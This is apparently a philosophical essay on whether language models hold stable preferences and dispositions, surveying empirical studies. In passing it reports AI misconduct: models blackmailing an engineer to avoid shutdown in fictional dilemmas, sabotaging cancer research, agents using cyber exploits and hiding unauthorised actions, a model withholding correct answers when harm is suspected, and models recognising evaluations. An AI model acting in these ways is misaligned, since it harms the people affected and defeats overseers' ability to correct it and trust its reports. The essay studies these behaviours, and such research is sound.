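In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière traces the instability to training. Developers train chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms conflict when, for example, a user wants help with something dangerous. Millière argues that training on rated answers steers a model towards safe responses to particular prompts, without giving it a general way to work out which norm should take priority. People can therefore often get a harmful answer by making the request look like an ordinary one for help. Millière calls such dispositions shallow and argues that newer models trained to reason before answering still have them.

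Goldstein and Levinstein add that pretraining, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's prompt shape an agent's behaviour at once, with no clear order of priority. They worry that an agent's apparent goals may be "a patchwork of competing dispositional sources" rather than a coherent set of desires.

The two explanations predict different failures, and there is evidence of both. If role play is the main cause, behaviour should change when the character changes and otherwise stay much the same. If shallow training is the main cause, superficial features of a prompt should affect behaviour even when the character stays the same.

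### What to vary and what to hold fixed

A stable disposition can produce different behavior in different situations, as when someone is polite to friends and rude to burglars. A test of stability should therefore change only things that ought not to matter, such as the wording or language of the prompt, the order of the options, or an unrelated topic earlier in the conversation. It should keep the options themselves, the information about them, the stakes and what the user wants the same.

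Linguists already have good tests of this kind. In one that Millière and Buckner describe, a model continues the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" and should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The singular noun "cabinet" is a deliberate distraction, included to detect models that match the verb to the nearest noun. A test of an agent could include similar distractions, such as a reminder of another goal that is irrelevant to the current task.

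Because models usually choose tokens partly at random, an experimenter also has to repeat each prompt. Suppose a model has a perfectly stable tendency to choose tea over coffee 80% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree with probability

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

so an experimenter who ran each of two wordings once might mistake this randomness for sensitivity to wording.

The test should also include some changes that ought to alter the model's answer. A model that always answered "B" would be stable under changes of wording, but it would still answer "B" after we swapped the two options, which would show that it had no preference between them.

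### Do a model's preferences fit together?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found more consistency than we would expect from the objection. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and required them to answer "A" or "B" to say which they preferred. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

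One sign of incoherence is a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so random answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a formula from the study of human choice:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

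μ is the average value that the model's choices imply for an outcome, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ uses the bell curve to convert the fraction into a probability. If the denominator is 1, the model chooses *x* about 98% of the time when the average for *x* is higher by 2, and about 58% of the time when it is higher by 0.2. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

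They also checked whether the values remained stable under changes that should make no difference. They translated the questions, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and put the questions after long records of software work. In GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the values correlated strongly across all conditions.

This is good evidence of stability, but a strong correlation is easier to get on such a varied list. A model that consistently ranks saving a child above receiving ten dollars, and puts the asteroid near the bottom, will produce similar values every time, even if its close choices depend on the wording. If a change of wording turned a gap of 0.2 into −0.2, the model would choose the outcome it had preferred 42% of the time instead of 58%, reversing its usual choice, but the correlation across 500 outcomes would barely change.

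Combining the results from both orders also hides one kind of instability. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it chooses each option 50% of the time overall, which looks like indifference.

### Answers that move with the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) measured the effect of answer order directly. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with random sampling turned off. Each question had four answers on a scale, such as "very important" to "not at all important". They presented the scale in both directions and asked the models for either the number of an answer or its full text.

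They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step was a third, and compared the effect of each change with the standard deviation of opinion across 15 countries, which was 0.114. Moving one answer in three by one step in the same direction would shift the average by about as much (0.111). Changing the format changed the answers of all five models, often by more than 0.114.

That comparison may make the effect sound larger than it is, because national averages hide most of the disagreement between individuals. A better baseline would be how far people's answers move when a survey reverses the scale. Still, the direction of a scale has nothing to do with, say, how important religion is, so a model whose answer depends on the direction has no robust disposition to give either answer.

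Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models to judge 600 pairs in a simulated hiring process. They again found that preferences were unstable when the format changed.

Khan and colleagues most sharply criticize the earlier study for requiring models to choose "A" or "B". In that study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked outright. Khan and colleagues report that the study's high-level findings did not replicate when the options also included indifference.

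A forced choice can exaggerate a preference, because in the formula the probability of choosing an outcome depends on the gap in value divided by the noise. A gap of 0.02 with noise of 0.01 also gives Φ(2), or 98%. A model might therefore choose one outcome almost every time because of a preference too slight to affect anything else it does.

However, offering indifference as an option doesn't necessarily reveal what the model really prefers. Developers plausibly train chat models to treat lives as equal, so "indifferent" may simply be the answer that training rewarded. To find out whether the lean matters, we would have to test whether it affects decisions in which nobody asks the model to compare countries, such as dividing a relief budget.

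### Saying and doing

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Mazeika and colleagues mostly studied stated preferences. To connect these with decisions, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. In more than 60% of cases, the largest models named the option that their earlier A-or-B choices had ranked highest. This suggests that the ranking isn't just a product of the A-or-B format, but the situations were hypothetical, so the result only connects one kind of statement with another.

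Agents provide better evidence because their actions have effects. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. An agent could attack a real system but say, if asked in a separate conversation, that such an attack would be harmful.

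People also do things they judge to be wrong, so this wouldn't prove that the agent had no disposition to avoid harm. But it would show that the agent had a disposition to condemn an action without a matching disposition to refrain from it. A questionnaire about harm would then be a poor predictor of what the agent does.

A model may act differently in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was being evaluated without saying so. Such descriptions can be misleading, but other methods supported the finding. If a model behaves well in these cases,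 we can't assume that it would do the same in ordinary use, even if the test matches a real task in every other relevant way.

### Does trained character carry over?

If Millière is right, teaching a model to behave well in one kind of situation should do little to improve its behaviour in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could further its goals by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three such dilemmas.

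They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced very similar dilemmas and behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

Training on another kind of example worked just as well with about 1/28 as much text. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The examples were much less like the test, because the AI had no tools and no decision to make. The resulting model also did better on a broad set of other tests than the models trained on examples in which the AI itself faced the dilemma.

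Kutasov and colleagues' results partly support Millière's diagnosis, because examples of good behaviour without reasons had little effect even on very similar cases. But the advice training shows that models can acquire dispositions that carry over from conversation to action. Shallowness therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model rather than on a fixed limit to what models can learn. However, the tests didn't cover the situation that most concerns Millière, in which someone searches for a prompt that will make the model misbehave.

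Dispositions also don't always carry over between contexts. On a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats an unfamiliar scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it by acting as fictional AIs usually do. Training on stories about admirable AIs improved its behaviour, even though the stories didn't feature blackmail. The role-play account would predict both results, because the name and the stories affect which character the model produces.

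In another experiment, they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Training on these documents together with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models then gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?". Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model, also answered the two questions differently, so it had apparently learned more about Claude's character than it had adopted.

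Seven months after the more encouraging results, Lindsey, of Anthropic, writes that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is good reason not to treat the advice training as typical.

### Are people any more stable?

People's choices also depend on how someone describes the options, and nobody concludes that people have no preferences. Some human inconsistencies even follow a rule. On one common model, the value now of receiving an amount *A* after *t* months is

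*V* = *A* / (1 + *kt*)

where *k* measures impatience. With *k* at 0.1, someone values $1,200 in three months at $923, so they will prefer $1,000 now. But if we delay both payments by a year, the smaller one is worth $455 to them and the larger one $480, so they will prefer to wait. Their preference reverses, although the formula and *k* remain the same.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a curve of this shape fits GPT-4o's choices closely. They excluded models that didn't answer consistently enough to produce a curve, so some models may not have one. But the example shows that a stable disposition can lead to different choices in different contexts. Before calling a model unstable, we should check whether a simple rule predicts the changes. Some simple rules, such as "choose the first option", could not describe a preference in the way a rule about delay could.

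Millière thinks that people, unlike models, can stop and think about which norms matter when someone tries to manipulate them, and override their first response. This makes people more resistant to manipulation, though far from immune. A fair comparison would therefore give both people and models a chance to reconsider. Suppose a model gives two conflicting answers only because the order of the options changed. If we show it both answers, and it settles on one that it keeps when we reverse the order again, the original conflict was more like a slip than a lack of preference.

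### A new agent in every conversation?

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If we ask a model for a poem today and play chess against it in a new conversation tomorrow, then on this view the agent playing chess wants to win but has no interest in poetry. It would therefore be a mistake to look for a single set of desires behind all of a model's conversations.

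Positing a separate agent for each context explains differences between tasks well, but it works less well for survey answers. If we say that reversing a survey's response scale creates a new agent that thinks religion is less important, we can explain any inconsistency by adding another agent. An agent that exists for only one answer also has no later behaviour to predict, so attributing beliefs and desires to it explains very little.

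The reply also doesn't remove the need for robustness. Even if the chess player exists for just one conversation, it wants to win only if it would have kept trying under slightly different conditions. We can test this by copying a conversation after its twentieth message and continuing each copy with the same request in different words. The copies share their whole history, so if they belong to a single agent with a robust goal, they should pursue the same end. If they often pursue different ends, the session doesn't have a robust goal.

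One way to test whether a model's dispositions are stable is to play twenty questions with it and regenerate the final reply, in which it reveals its object. The regenerated replies name different objects, so the model had not settled on a particular one, such as a violin, beforehand. But every object fits the model's earlier answers. The result is therefore evidence against a hidden plan, but it is consistent with a stable aim of playing the game properly.

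The reply also doesn't easily explain what sessions have in common. Training made Sonnet 4 less likely to choose blackmail in new conversations, none of which had memory of the others. If each conversation is a separate agent, we still need to explain why so many agents are alike, and the obvious explanation is that the same weights produce them.

### One goal underneath?

Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour. A model with this goal would write cheerfully for one user and gloomily for another, and might tell each what they wanted to hear. Its statements would then differ from its beliefs, so the instability would be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs.

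This would explain much role play, since a user who asks for a villain is usually pleased to get one. To explain more than that, it has to predict that a model's answers should change when a change in the prompt gives information about what the user wants, and not otherwise. Reversing a survey scale gives no such information, so Khan and colleagues' results count against pleasing the user as a complete explanation. So does the effect of changing an AI's name in a story.

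Chat models also do things that displease users, such as refusing their requests. We could explain this by saying that a model wants to please its developers, or the people who rated its answers in training. But if we choose whom it wants to please only after seeing what it does, nothing could refute the explanation. To test it fairly, we would have to state in advance what users, developers and raters would each want, and then use cases where they disagree.

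The claim about lying needs separate evidence from inside the model. In an informal experiment from November 2025, Goel and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions they gave it, each with two possible answers. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to features that detect harm and a feature connected with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

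The model could therefore give a wrong answer even when it still had what it needed to give the right one. That resembles lying, but a liar who knew every answer and wanted to mislead would score close to 0%, and the model scored 48.1%. It might have reliably withheld the answer on about half of the questions, or it might have lost access to the answer and guessed. If it guessed, "withholding" may be a better description than "lying".

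To support the reply, researchers would need to find a belief-like state that stays the same while a model tells different users different things. They would also need to show that what the model says depends on what each user wants. They would probably have to look at the model's activations to do this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what a model writes may be revealing less of how it reaches an answer.

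### What has the disposition?

When we say that "the model" has a disposition, we could mean the weights, a single conversation or the character that appears in it. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to something bound to the conversation, a thread of steps in which each passes the record of the conversation to the next. The weights are a poor candidate because they don't compute anything by themselves. So is the machine, because it can serve many users at once and a conversation can move to another machine. A company can even switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to replace what we are talking to.

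Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to these threads. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief. This standard is deliberately low, so even a Roomba with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs about the layout. The concept lets us describe a thread's behaviour without deciding whether the thread has real beliefs.

We can naturally attribute the desire to win a particular game of chess to a thread, because the desire begins and ends with the conversation. This makes less sense for tendencies that come from training, such as checking one's work, because they depend on the weights. However, the same weights can also produce characters who never check their work.

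Keeling and Street (2026) use "characters" to mean the person-like things that language models simulate, which at least appear to have stable dispositions. They discuss Jonathan Birch's view that characters exist only in the user's mind. Birch argues that several models may contribute to one conversation, so there is no continuing thing with a mind that the character could be.

However, a disposition survives a change of model if the new model reads the conversation so far and keeps working towards the same goal in the same way. We could test this by switching models halfway through a task and blocking the method the first one was using. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar preferences, so switching between two such models might make little difference. If the goal changed with the model, that would support Birch's doubts about whether anything continued.

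A disposition can therefore belong to a model's weights or to a character in one conversation, and we need to know which before we can test it properly. If we want to know whether a chess player in one conversation is trying to win, it doesn't matter how the same weights behave when someone asks for a poem. But if we want to know whether Sonnet 4's weights carry a disposition against sabotage, we also need scenarios in which the AI isn't called Claude. The model behaved better under that name, so testing only with it would make the disposition look more general than it is.
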